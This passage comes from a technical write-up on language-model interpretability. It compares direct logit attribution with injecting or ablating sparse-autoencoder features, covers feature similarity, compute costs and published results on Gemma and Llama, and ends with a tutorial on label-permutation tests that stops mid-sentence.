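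The pointer-like results have a natural explanation, which is that a feature for copying words has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. A profile indexed by vocabulary token can't represent a role that stays the same while the affected logits change. It might work better to record the shift for the correct token to copy in each context. The paper's joint-ablation test is similar in that it measures accuracy rather than the effect on a fixed token.

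### How much the classes show

The finding that directed rays are rare looks solid for this layer and these prompts, since only 25 of the 10,632 classified value-like features are directed rays. But it doesn't show that most features are inconsistent. A feature with a concentration score of 0.6 would fail the ray test, yet its normalised average would still have a length of about 0.77 and be quite informative. "Undefined" is the largest class in all three dictionaries, and it means only that none of the labels fit. I would therefore use the score rather than the class when building profiles.

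The difference between value-like and pointer-like features comes from the low-dimensional classes. Rays were, if anything, more common among pointer-like features (3 of 239, or 1.3%, against 0.2%), though three cases are too few to conclude much. Part of the difference may be due to the number of contexts. Any eight vectors fit in eight dimensions, so a feature with exactly eight contexts would pass the eight-dimensional test even if its shifts were unrelated. The paper treats results from fewer than 32 contexts as exploratory, but the features keep their class. Pointer-like features are active almost everywhere in their tasks and should easily reach 64 contexts, whereas nearly half of the value-like features didn't have eight usable ones.

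Two other choices could affect the counts. FEGA doesn't centre the logits over the vocabulary, so a change common to all tokens counts as agreement when its sign is constant and as disagreement when its sign varies. It also discards only shifts smaller than $10^{-12}$. In the paper's validation run, the model used 16-bit arithmetic, whose rounding errors are far larger, so some of the diffuse shifts could be rounding noise that normalisation has scaled up.

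### Consistency under injection

FEGA ablates features, so its percentages may not apply to profiles built by injection. Ablation removes $z_j d_j$, and $z_j$ varies between contexts, so the lengths of the shifts partly reflect how active the feature was. Injection at a fixed $\alpha$ adds the same vector each time, so the shifts vary only with the state of the stream and the later layers' response.

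Ablation and injection can also differ because redundancy can mask a feature's effect when it is ablated. When the resulting shifts are close to zero, their directions mean little, and together they can look diffuse even if the feature has a consistent effect when injected.

However, consistency under injection depends on the strength. In the toy model, feature $f$ has the following shifts from the two starting points used earlier:

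| $\alpha$ | From $h = (0, 0, 0.5)$ | From $h = (0, 0, 2)$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.3, 0) | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.35 |
| 2 | (1.2, 2.2) | (1.2, 3.2) | 0.99 |

With only two contexts, the concentration score equals this cosine. By FEGA's threshold, $f$ would count as a directed ray at $\alpha = 2$ but not at $\alpha = 0.5$, where the neuron responds in only one of the contexts. In a real transformer, very strong injection drives the logits towards the same values in every context, which can also raise the score. A high score is therefore more convincing if the score is also high at the feature's typical activation.

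Outside the linear range, each feature also needs separate profiles for positive and negative injections, because the two can promote seemingly unrelated things. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the features behind a chatbot's personas, describes some features like this. For example, some narrative features bring out the Assistant persona when steered negatively.

Reversing the sign of every shift leaves $C_{\text{ray}}$ unchanged, so we can compare ablation and injection scores without the sign flip needed to compare the shifts themselves.

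### Measuring the similarity of two features

Two features have similar effects if their logit shifts point in similar directions. Over a shared set of contexts $c$, the natural measure is the cosine of their effects:

$$s(j,k) = \frac{\sum_c \langle \Delta_j^c, \Delta_k^c \rangle}{\sqrt{\sum_c \lVert \Delta_j^c \rVert^2 \; \sum_c \lVert \Delta_k^c \rVert^2}}$$

This equals the cosine of two long vectors, each made by joining all of one feature's shifts. It can differ from the cosine of the average shifts. If two features both raise a token in the same half of the contexts and lower it by the same amount in the other half, then $s = 1$, but both averages are zero and their cosine is undefined. This is another reason to keep all the shifts rather than only their average.

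Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use this definition with ablation and call it causal similarity. They prove that it splits into two factors if the Jacobian $J$ is the same for every input. The proof is short:

1. To first order, removing feature $j$ changes the logits by $-z_j J d_j$.
2. The average inner product of two features' effects is $\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]\, \langle J d_j, J d_k \rangle$, because only the activations vary between inputs.
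3. For the same reason, the average squared length of feature $j$'s effect is $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\, \lVert J d_j \rVert^2$.
4. Dividing the inner product by the square root of the two squared lengths gives the cosine.

The result is

$$s(j,k) = \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\, \mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}}_{\text{co-activation}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\langle J d_j, J d_k \rangle}{\lVert J d_j \rVert\, \lVert J d_k \rVert}}_{\text{cosine of transformed directions}}$$

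The first factor lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the features are active on the same inputs. The second measures whether the later layers turn the two decoder directions into similar logit shifts.

The causal similarity of two features cannot exceed their co-activation. Suppose two features have identical effects on the logits and each is active at the same strength on 1% of tokens, but they share only a tenth of those tokens. Their co-activation is 0.1, so their causal similarity is also 0.1, and it would be zero if they were never active together.

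The second factor can differ greatly from the cosine of the decoder directions. Suvorikova and colleagues give an example with perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$, where the later layers ignore $u$ but respond to $v$. If one feature writes in the direction $u + 0.1v$ and another in the direction $u - 0.1v$, their decoder cosine is 0.98, but their effects on the logits are exactly opposite. Perpendicular decoder directions can also have identical effects.

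In a real transformer, $J$ changes with the input, and the factorisation no longer holds exactly. A weaker result still holds: the first-order similarity is limited by a version of co-activation that also counts how strongly the later layers respond. Suvorikova and colleagues also bound the error from ignoring curvature. For fixed features and inputs, this error shrinks in proportion to the size of the ablation. The bound requires a limit on the model's second derivatives along the whole path from the original stream to the ablated one, because a threshold further along the path may not affect the derivatives at the starting point.

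These results are mathematical, and the paper doesn't measure causal similarity in a language model. Its experiments compare dictionaries by their activation patterns, and they show that co-activation depends on the text. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, dictionaries with different random seeds matched slightly less well on stories about family than on stories about animals. About a third of the difference came from changes in co-activation, and the rest came from changes in how active each feature was. The overall difference between topics wasn't clear in three larger models when the researchers used ten seeds.

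### Why injection removes the co-activation factor

When a researcher injects both features in the same contexts, constants replace the activations. Feature $j$ gets strength $\alpha_j$ and feature $k$ gets $\alpha_k$ every time, so the first factor becomes

$$\frac{\alpha_j \alpha_k}{\sqrt{\alpha_j^2\, \alpha_k^2}} = 1$$

for positive strengths. Only the cosine of the transformed directions remains. The two strengths needn't be equal, so each feature can have its own typical activation as long as it stays the same across contexts.

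Something similar holds when the Jacobian varies. For small injections, the similarity is approximately

$$s(j,k) \approx \frac{d_j^\top \bar{M} d_k}{\sqrt{(d_j^\top \bar{M} d_j)\,(d_k^\top \bar{M} d_k)}}, \qquad \bar{M} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_c J_c^\top J_c$$

where $J_c$ is the Jacobian in context $c$. The matrix $\bar{M}$ is the same for every pair of features, so a difference between pairs comes from their decoder directions and not from when each feature is active.

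Comparing two features' shifts only works if both features are injected in the same contexts. At $\alpha = 0.5$, feature $f$'s shifts in the two toy contexts have a cosine similarity of 0.35, so two copies of the same feature could look unrelated if they were injected in different contexts. Choosing each feature's contexts from the text that activates it creates this problem.

Injection similarity measures how similarly the later layers respond to two directions, even if the model never produces both in the same kind of text. Ablation similarity also depends on whether the two features are active together. If co-activation matters, it's clearer to report it as a separate number than to mix it into the similarity.

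### A second feature in the toy model

Let feature $g$ have the decoder direction $(0, 1, 0)$, which writes directly to token B's logit. Feature $f$ has the direction $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, so the two decoder directions have cosine 0. DLA gives $(0.6, 0)$ for $f$ and $(0, 1)$ for $g$, which also have cosine 0, so the features have no similarity by either measure.

Injection gives a different answer when the neuron is on. From $h = (0, 0, 2)$ at $\alpha = 2$, the shifts are $(1.2, 3.2)$ for $f$ and $(0, 2)$ for $g$, so the cosine is

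$$\frac{1.2 \times 0 + 3.2 \times 2}{\sqrt{1.2^2 + 3.2^2} \times 2} = \frac{6.4}{6.84} \approx 0.94$$

Feature $f$ mostly raises B through the neuron, while $g$ raises B directly.

| Start | $\alpha$ | Shift from $f$ | Shift from $g$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0, 2)$ | 2 | (1.2, 3.2) | (0, 2) | 0.94 |
| $(0, 0, 0.5)$ | 2 | (1.2, 2.2) | (0, 2) | 0.88 |
| $(0, 0, 0.5)$ | 0.5 | (0.3, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0 |

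In the last row the neuron stays off, and the cosine is 0, as DLA predicts. In the middle row, the first-order formula also predicts a cosine of 0, because it uses the Jacobian at $(0, 0, 0.5)$, where the neuron is off. That prediction is wrong because the injection is strong enough to switch the neuron on.

These cosines use uncentred shifts because the toy model has only two tokens. After centring, each shift reduces to a single number, the gap between A and B, so every cosine is either 1 or −1 unless a shift is zero. Centring is the better choice with a real vocabulary, where this problem doesn't arise.

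### Comparing a whole dictionary

A dictionary of 16,000 features has about 128 million pairs, but the stored vectors make comparing them all manageable. If $R$ is a matrix with $R R^\top = G_{\text{centred}}$, then replacing each $\delta$ with $\delta R$ makes ordinary dot products equal the inner products of the centred logit shifts. Each feature's vectors are then joined across contexts, and the joined vector is scaled to length one, so that a single matrix product gives every similarity.

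A cosine of, say, 0.3 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even unrelated features will have positive similarities if most disturbances at a layer flatten the prediction in roughly the same way. The covariance-matched control directions from the previous section can provide the baseline if you inject them in the same contexts and compute their cosines too. Each feature appears in 15,999 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and a test on the matrix has to allow for that.

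## When direct logit attribution is enough and when to inject

Injecting a whole dictionary can take millions of model runs, while direct logit attribution (DLA) takes none. DLA is therefore the better choice when the tokens it picks out are the ones that respond when a feature is injected or removed. Several groups have tested whether these tokens match, and found that it depends mainly on the layer and on whether the feature's token list is about one recognisable thing.

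### Counting the runs

DLA needs one vector-matrix product per feature. In Gemma-2-2B this is about 590 million multiplications, so 500 features need roughly $3 \times 10^{11}$.

Injecting the same 500 features in 64 contexts at three strengths takes

$$500 \times 64 \times 3 = 96{,}000$$

modified runs, plus 64 clean ones. Processing one token in Gemma-2-2B takes roughly 2.6 billion multiplications. If every prompt has 32 tokens and every run starts from the beginning, the total is about $8 \times 10^{15}$, or 27,000 times the cost of DLA.

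Reusing the clean run's attention keys and values for positions before the injection avoids most of this work, because the injection doesn't affect those positions. If the injection is at the last position and the logits are read there too, only one token has to go through the later layers. This reduces the compute by a factor of 32, and starting from the dictionary's layer saves more, but injection still takes several hundred times as much compute as DLA. Reading the logits at later positions loses part of the saving, because every token from the injection onwards has to be processed again.

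Injecting 100 control directions in the same contexts at the same strengths takes 19,200 more runs, and repeating everything with negative strengths doubles the total. Even without controls, the basic design needs over 3 million runs for a dictionary of 16,384 features. Compute is therefore a minor concern for a few hundred features in a small model, but a serious one for a full dictionary.

Published compute estimates can be misleading. Clamping means fixing a feature's activation at a high value and recording how the logits change. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing every MLP feature in Gemma-2-2B this way takes about $10^{14}$ operations, which is less than their figure for direct logit attribution. By their own rule of thumb for the compute a run needs, $10^{14}$ operations is enough for fewer than ten passes over their 32 short prompts. Clamping each feature separately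 needs at least one pass per feature, so the estimate seems to leave out the number of features.

### What DLA does well

DLA is exact for the direct path, apart from the normalisation. It is the right way to test a claim that a feature's own vector points towards "Paris", because an injection would only mix in the responses of later layers.

It also can't push the model into an abnormal state, as a very strong injection can, because it never runs the model.

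DLA is also easy to reproduce. Two researchers with the same weights and dictionary will get the same numbers if they centre and normalise in the same way. With injection, they could get different profiles for the same feature without either making a mistake, because they chose different prompts, positions or strengths. Publishing these choices solves most of the problem.

Finally, DLA doesn't need text that activates the feature, so it helps with "dead" features, which never activate on the texts used to study them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma-2-2B dictionaries and wrote prompts based on the tokens that DLA and clamping had picked out. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in residual-stream dictionaries and 9% of those in MLP dictionaries. Each feature got 1,600 prompts, so some may have activated just because so many were tried.

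### Agreement by layer

Arad and colleagues built their output score to test DLA's predictions. They take the 20 tokens that DLA ranks highest for a feature, inject the feature into a neutral prompt, and look at whichever of the 20 the model now ranks best. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|\mathcal{V}|$ tokens, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|\mathcal{V}|}\right) p$$

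with and without the injection, and the score is the difference. Any token with a sizeable probability also has a rank near the top, so the bracket is close to 1. The score is therefore roughly the probability gained by the most successful of DLA's tokens.

For one feature in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, DLA agrees with the effect of amplifying the feature. DLA links it to "hair" in various spellings, and the feature has an output score of 0.81. When the researchers amplified it moderately, the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl whose hair was a mess.

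About 60% of features had output scores below 0.01, so none of DLA's top 20 tokens gained even about one percentage point. Output scores are near zero in the early layers and high in the late ones. In the layers between, features scored low on both the input and the output measure, so their token lists matched neither what activates them nor what they promote.

The injections in this test are strong enough that they may push the logits towards DLA's prediction, which biases the test towards agreement. The low scores in early layers are therefore convincing evidence that DLA fails there, but some of the agreement in late layers may come from the strength of the injections alone.

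Ablation avoids that problem because it only removes what was already in the stream. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features tied to a single vocabulary item, such as "triangle". They searched 3.9 million features in six models for decoder directions much closer to one token's input embedding than to any other's. This left 1 to 328 features per layer to ablate.

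For each of these single-token features, they removed the feature wherever it was active in 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens and averaged the change in its token's logit. As controls, they used random features from the same dictionary whose average activation was within a factor of two of the feature's. In 178 of the 208 combinations of layer, model and dictionary, removing the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls, after correction for multiple testing. Of the 30 exceptions, 24 came from Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model in this comparison.

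In Gemma models the input embedding and the unembedding are the same matrix, so these are also features for which DLA gives an unusually clear answer. Their effects grow with depth, as this table of average logit changes shows:

| Model and dictionary | First quarter of layers | Last quarter of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | −0.020 | −0.262 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 |
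| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | −0.010 | −0.043 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 |

(GemmaScope and BatchTopK are two families of dictionaries, trained with different recipes.)

Llama-3.1-8B shows the opposite pattern, with average changes of −1.83 at layer 1, −0.99 at layer 16 and −0.11 at layer 30. The explanation probably involves Llama's separate input and output embedding matrices. A direction close to a token's input embedding may not align with that token's unembedding, so its DLA for that token can be small. Liu and Deng found that almost no features in Llama's first layers have a coherent DLA token list, although many match a coherent group of input tokens. The large effects in early layers therefore look mostly indirect, because later layers respond to the token's identity and change its logit. DLA would miss most of that change, even though the affected token is the obvious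 one.

Only part of the effect at layer 1 is specific to single-token features. In a separate comparison at that layer, Cho and colleagues removed the other features closest to the same embeddings. This lowered the token's logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features.

Cho and colleagues also report that, in Gemma, removing early features disrupted later layers 4 to 16 times as much in total as removing late ones. This fits the idea that early features mostly act indirectly, but early layers also have more layers after them to disrupt. In a 26-layer model, layers in the first quarter have on average seven to nine times as many layers after them as those in the last quarter. If the total is a sum over layers, this could account for much of the difference.

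### How large the effects are

An ablation can confirm DLA's prediction with statistical confidence even when the effect is tiny. For single-token features in Gemma-2-2B's GemmaScope dictionaries, the median change in the token's logit was −0.0024, which lowers the token's odds by about a quarter of a percent if the other logits stay the same. Across the seven combinations of model and dictionary that cover all layers, the medians ranged from −0.002 to −0.37. The averages are much larger in magnitude than the medians, so a minority of features must produce most of the effect.

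Liu and Deng found much larger effects. They first filtered features using DLA alone, keeping a feature if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its scores are concentrated on few tokens. On average, 24% of features per layer pass in Gemma-2-2B, 26% in Gemma-2-9B and 21% in Llama-3.1-8B. These shares depend on the cut-offs, which they set at the median of one layer two-thirds of the way through each model.

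They then sampled 100 passing features in each of eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight of Llama-3.1-8B, for 16 sweeps in total. For each feature, they took the text that activates it most strongly, cut the text off at the token where activation peaks, removed the feature there and measured the change in the logit of DLA's top token. They paired each feature with a control that failed all three criteria, was active at the same position and had a decoder direction whose length matched to within 5%. Depending on the layer, 51 to 99 of the 100 features had a suitable control.

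The median absolute change was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits for the chosen features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls. The chosen feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. In Gemma-2-9B, the median for the chosen features stayed between 0.8 and 1.4 from layer 5 to layer 25, then rose to 7.1 at layer 40.

These numbers are hundreds of times larger than the typical Gemma effects in the single-token study, but the two results needn't conflict. Liu and Deng measured each feature where it was most active, while Cho and colleagues averaged over every position where it was active. Liu and Deng also report absolute changes, so increases and decreases don't cancel.

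The early-layer result is also compatible with the near-zero output scores of Arad and colleagues. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, the median change was 1.36 logits, which multiplies or divides a token's odds by about four. An increase of that size raises a token's probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 4 in 100,000. The change is clear in the logit but far too small to show up in a score based on probability. The two groups also chose their features differently, since Arad and colleagues sampled at random and Liu and Deng kept only features with coherent lists.

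Liu and Deng matched their control feature to the chosen one on the length of $d_j$ but apparently not on the activation $z_j$. Ablation removes $z_j d_j$, and the chosen feature is at its peak while the control only needs to be active at the same place. The vector removed for the control may therefore be much shorter, which could explain part of the gap. Cho and colleagues matched on activation, and in Gemma-2-2B their effect held even among the least active quarter of features.

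There is also no particular reason to expect a control feature to affect the chosen feature's top token. This objection doesn't apply to Liu and Deng's measurements of the KL divergence, because they cover the whole vocabulary. The median was 0.02–0.38 for chosen features and 0.0001–0.005 for controls. But the KL divergence also depends on the length of the removed vector, so the problem with the activations remains.

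Neither study would reveal a feature like "primary", which made the model write "school". Each measures the logit of one token, chosen in advance because the feature's vector points at it. A change in that logit confirms that DLA has found a real effect, but the full logit shift is needed to tell whether the feature changes other tokens' logits more. The results also provide little evidence about the roughly three-quarters of features that fail Liu and Deng's filter.

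The result also depends on the dictionary. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope and BatchTopK both have a feature for "al", as in "et al." Removing GemmaScope's feature lowered the logit of "al" by 0.38, while removing BatchTopK's lowered it by 2.72. A result for one dictionary's "al" feature therefore applies to that feature and not to the concept in general, whichever measure produced it.

After each ablation in Llama-3.1-8B, Cho and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at the same layer by the unembedding and checked the target token's rank. The rank stayed within twice its old value for 97.7% of features, which they call locally redundant. Yet the median change in the final logits, −0.37, was the largest of all the combinations they tested. Rank is a coarse measure, but this result shows how little a reading at the feature's own layer may reveal about its effect on the output.

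### Descriptions and steering

If injection captures effects that DLA misses, descriptions based on injection should be better. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by clamping each feature on 32 random passages of 32 tokens, then averaging the change in each token's logit over all positions and passages. A language model wrote one description from the tokens whose logits changed most, and another from the tokens at the top and bottom of the DLA list. The model under study generated three sets of text with different features amplified, and the model that wrote the descriptions had to pick the set that matched a given description, which guessing would get right a third of the time.

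| Features | DLA | Clamping | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 56.5% | 54.9% | ±2.2 |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | 42.8% | 43.4% | ±2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP layers | 48.2% | 53.1% | ±2.9 |

Clamping had no clear overall advantage, which is surprising because the test texts also came from clamping. The comparison isn't quite even, since the description writer was given 50 tokens from each end of the DLA list but only 20 from each end of the clamping list. Averaging over 1,024 positions also cancels effects that change sign between contexts. The figures are averages over layers too, so they hide that DLA's descriptions were worse in early layers and gradually improved. Still, a researcher who only wants a short phrase for each feature gains little from replacing DLA with an averaged injection.

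Injection is more clearly useful for checking which of DLA's descriptions to trust. Arad and colleagues amplified features in 50 prompts and counted how often DLA's top 20 tokens appeared in the generated text. Without selection, the average was 0.5–0.6 appearances per text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to 1.1–1.4, while keeping random subsets of the same size made no significant difference. Part of the gain comes from favouring late layers, but selecting by layer alone raised the average to only about 0.8.

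This count is somewhat circular, because it uses the same token lists as the output score. AxBench, a benchmark that compares steering methods, is a more independent test. For the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are gains of 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered features. They describe a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their results with the lower scores that AxBench's developers had reported. Prompting the model still scored higher, at about 1.07. But screening takes little compute, because it needs only one injection per feature.

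### Measures between DLA and injection

Gradients can account for some of the later layers' response without a separate run for every feature. The best-known method is attribution patching, which estimates an intervention's effect from a derivative. A researcher chooses one number $m$ to explain, such as the difference between two logits, then runs the model forwards and backwards once to get its gradient with respect to the stream at the dictionary's layer. The estimated effect of injecting feature $j$ is

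$$\Delta m \approx \alpha\, d_j \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

Because the gradient doesn't depend on the feature, one forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every feature in the dictionary. With 64 contexts, 64 forward and 64 backward passes replace the 96,000 injections, as long as a single $m$ is enough.

Computing the full list of logit shifts requires $J d_j$, where $J$ is the Jacobian from the section on injection strength. Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes this product in one pass per feature and context, so 500 features in 64 contexts take 32,000 passes. Each pass covers all strengths because the estimate is proportional to $\alpha$. With thousands of features, it takes less compute to calculate the whole Jacobian from the dictionary's layer to the final residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B this takes 2,304 backward passes per context, one for each entry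 of the stream, and each feature then needs only a matrix multiplication.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, is one of these methods, since it uses a derivative of the later layers to read internal vectors. Averaging $J$ over many contexts is one way to get a single matrix that is as easy to reuse as the unembedding. The average includes typical indirect effects but loses the differences between contexts.

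All these gradient methods fix the slope of each non-linearity at its value on the clean stream. They account for which neurons are already on, how attention weights would begin to change, and how the normalisation scale responds. They ignore any change in slope that the injection causes, so a neuron that the injection would switch on contributes nothing.

Query Lens (June 2026) adds indirect effects to a reading based on weights. But without a prompt, there is no real residual stream to determine which neurons are on or where the attention heads attend, so the researcher has to make assumptions about both, whatever paths the calculation includes.

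Lists of tokens can also be hard to interpret. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) addresses this by learning a sparse dictionary from the unembedding matrix and explaining a token's score through features that many tokens share. Researchers can then compare readings that favour different tokens, and some untidy DLA lists may become easier to read. But the method explains scores a lens has already produced, so it can't recover an indirect effect that the lens left out.

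The toy model shows how these approximations differ. The table gives the estimated shift in token B's logit for feature $f$ at $\alpha = 2$, where the neuron is off in the first context and on in the second:

| Measure | From $h = (0, 0, 0.5)$ | From $h = (0, 0, 2)$ | Later layers' non-linearities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | 0 | 0 | None |
| Jacobian averaged over both contexts | +1.6 | +1.6 | Average slopes |
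| Gradient in each context | 0 | +3.2 | Slopes at the clean stream |
| Injection | +2.2 | +3.2 | All |

The gradient misses the entire effect in the first context but is exact in the second, where the neuron stays on throughout. The averaged Jacobian gives a nonzero effect in both contexts, but the size is wrong in each.

Averaging the gradient over many points between $h$ and $h + \alpha d$ fixes the threshold problem. In the first context, B's slope is zero until $\alpha = 0.625$ and 1.6 after that, so the total is $1.6 \times 1.375 = 2.2$, the same as for injection. But the path is different for every feature, so each feature needs its own gradients and the main saving in compute disappears. Injecting the feature is simpler and takes one run.

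### Choosing a measure

The two measures work well together. A researcher can compute DLA for the whole dictionary, then inject a random sample of features from each layer at their typical activation and check how often DLA's top tokens gain in centred logits. The sample has to include features with incoherent token lists, since leaving them out would overstate DLA's accuracy. If DLA is right for 90 of 100 features in a layer, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy in that layer is about 83% to 94%. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the claim, and the features DLA gets wrong may be the interesting ones.

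| Situation | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is only about which tokens the feature's vector points at | DLA | It is exact for the direct path |
| The feature is in the stream after the last layer | DLA, with the normalisation recomputed from a real run | No later layer can respond |
| A whole dictionary needs short descriptions, mostly for late layers | DLA, then injection of a random sample | Clamping showed no clear overall advantage |
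| The feature is in an early or middle layer | Injection | DLA's top tokens rarely gain there |
| The DLA list is incoherent | Injection, also read at later positions | The feature may act through attention or later MLPs |
| The question is which of many features affect one logit difference | Attribution patching, then injection of the top candidates and a random sample | One gradient per context covers every feature |
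| The effect may have a threshold or change sign with strength | Injection at several strengths | DLA and gradients are proportional to $\alpha$ |
| The question is whether the model relied on the feature in a given text | Ablation | Injection tests a different state |
| The goal is to choose features for steering | DLA, then one injection per feature | The output score removes many poor candidates |
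| The goal is to compare the total effects of groups of features | Injection in shared contexts | DLA leaves out indirect effects, which may differ between the groups |

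## How to build a label-permutation test

A permutation test starts from the hypothesis that the labels carry no information about the measured shifts. Suppose a researcher sorts features into place names and punctuation, injects them all, and finds that the place-name features raise a certain logit more. If the hypothesis were true, randomly reassigning the labels among the same features would often produce a difference at least as large. The researcher repeats the reassignment many times and counts how often it does.

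Ronald Fisher described the permutation test in 1935 and assumed that the researcher would use every possible reassignment of the labels. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) trace the more common practice of drawing a random sample of reassignments to a 1957 paper. They wrote for geneticists, who compare thousands of genes between a few groups of tissue samples, but the arithmetic is the same for features.

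### The steps

1. Write down the hypothesis, the statistic and the direction that counts as extreme, before looking at the shifts.
2. Inject every feature and store the shifts.
3. Compute the statistic with the real labels. Call it $t_{\text{obs}}$.
4. Shuffle the labels, keep the group sizes the same, and recompute the statistic from the stored shifts.
5. Repeat step 4 $P$ times and count the shuffles whose statistic is at least $t_{\text{obs}}$. Call this count $b$.
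6. Report $p = (b+1)/(P+1)$.

```
t_obs = stat(shifts, labels)
b = 0
for i in range(P):
    t = stat(shifts, shuffle(labels))
    if t >= t_obs - 1e-9:      # tolerance for rounding
        b += 1
p = (b + 1) / (P + 1)
```

The tolerance matters because a computer can get slightly different sums when it adds the same numbers in a different order. Without it, the statistic for a shuffle that reproduces the real grouping could fall just below $t_{\text{obs}}$, and the shuffle would not be counted.

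The model runs only in step 2. Shuffling reassigns the labels without changing the measurements, so 10,000 shuffles of 500 features require about five million additions of stored numbers, which takes a laptop seconds at most.

If the researcher used the labels to choose which features to inject, they have to choose again for every shuffle, and the new choices will usually include features that haven't been injected. They can avoid running new injections for each shuffle by injecting every candidate feature at the start and storing the resulting shifts.

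The statistic can be almost anything, such as a difference in means, a difference in medians, or the average similarity within a group. The test is valid for any of these as long as the researcher picks one in advance. A researcher who tries ten statistics and reports the smallest p-value has to repeat that search on every shuffle.

### An exact example with eight features

Suppose a researcher injects eight features and records the shift in one target token's logit. Four features have the label X and four have the label Y:

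- X: 2.2, 1.9, 1.4, 0.7 (mean 1.55)
- Y: 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 (mean 0.45)

The statistic is the mean of X minus the mean of Y, which is 1.10. The number of ways to choose which four of the eight features get the label X is

$$\binom{8}{4} = 70$$

That is few enough to check them all. These five give the largest differences:

| Shifts of the features labelled X | Difference in means |
|---|---|
| 2.2, 1.9, 1.4, 0.9 | 1.20 |
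| 2.2, 1.9, 1.4, 0.7 (the real labels) | 1.10 |
| 2.2, 1.9, 1.4, 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2.2, 1.9, 1.4, 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 2.2, 1.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.85 |

Only two labellings reach 1.10, and one of them is the real one. The one-sided p-value is therefore $2/70 \approx 0.029$.

A two-sided test also counts differences of −1.10 or less. Swapping X and Y in any labelling reverses the sign of the difference, so there are two of these as well, and the two-sided p-value is $4/70 \approx 0.057$. Only the one-sided p-value is below the usual 5% cut-off. Researchers can use it if they predicted before the experiment that X features would raise the logit more. If they noticed the direction afterwards, they have to use the two-sided value.

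Small groups also limit how strong the evidence can get. With four features in each group, the smallest possible p-value is $1/70 \approx 0.014$ for a one-sided test and $2/70 \approx 0.029$ for a two-sided test. With three in each group there are only 20 labellings, so the two-sided p-value can't go below 0.10, however far apart the groups are.

With larger groups, checking every labelling becomes impractical. Two groups of 20 have about 138 billion labellings, so researchers check a random sample, which adds some noise to the p-value. In the eight-feature example, 999 random shuffles would usually give a one-sided p-value between 0.019 and 0.040, compared with the exact test's 0.029.

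### Exchangeability

The calculation treats all 70 labellings as equally probable if the hypothesis is true, a condition called exchangeability. Assigning labels at random, as in a drug trial, guarantees this condition. Features don't get their categories at random, so for them exchangeability is an assumption, and it fails if something else affects both the label and the shift. The layer is an obvious candidate, and one remedy is to shuffle labels only within each layer.

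Hemerik and Goeman (2014) state the condition formally in *Exact testing with random permutations*. Let $X$ be the data, $G$ the set of permitted shuffles, and $T(gX)$ the statistic after shuffle $g$. If the hypothesis is true, the joint distribution of the values $T(gX)$ over all $g$ in $G$ must be the same whether $X$ is the real data or a shuffled copy of it.

The permitted shuffles also have to form what mathematicians call a group:

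- Leaving the labels as they are counts as a permitted shuffle.
- For every permitted shuffle, the shuffle that undoes it is permitted too.
- Doing two permitted shuffles in a row gives another permitted shuffle.

The set of all shuffles meets these conditions, and so does the set of all shuffles within layers. Hemerik and Goeman warn that the set of "balanced" shuffles, which some researchers have used because they seem fairer, does not meet them. In the eight-feature example, a balanced shuffle gives the new X group two features from the old X group and two from the old Y group.

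There are 36 such labellings. The largest difference among them is 0.75, so none reaches 1.10, and counting the real labelling as well gives $p = 1/37 \approx 0.027$. This procedure isn't sound, even though its result is close to the correct 0.029. If the hypothesis is true, a p-value of 0.027 should occur at most 2.7% of the time. But when each of the 70 labellings is treated in turn as the real one, 4 of them give a larger difference than all of their own balanced shuffles, so the false-positive rate is 5.7%, about twice what it should be.

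If the original labelling is extreme, balanced shuffles are systematically less extreme because they mix the two groups evenly. A random shuffle sometimes leaves most of a group together.

### Why the p-value is (b + 1)/(P + 1)

Phipson and Smyth show that $b/P$, the share of shuffles that reached the observed value, is the wrong p-value to report, and that the error can be serious when a researcher runs many tests.

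The correct formula comes from ranking. Put the observed statistic in a list with the $P$ shuffled ones. If the hypothesis is true, the real labelling is just one more random labelling, so its statistic is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $P+1$. The probability that it ranks among the top $b+1$ is

$$\frac{b+1}{P+1}$$

Ties can only lower the true probability. The exact example fits the same formula, because one of the 69 other labellings reaches 1.10, which gives $(1+1)/(69+1) = 2/70$.

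With $b/P$, the p-value is zero whenever no shuffle reaches the observed value, and this happens with probability $1/(P+1)$ even if the hypothesis is true. For a continuous statistic with many possible labellings, the false-positive rate of a test that rejects when $b/P \le \alpha$ (here the significance level, not the injection strength) is

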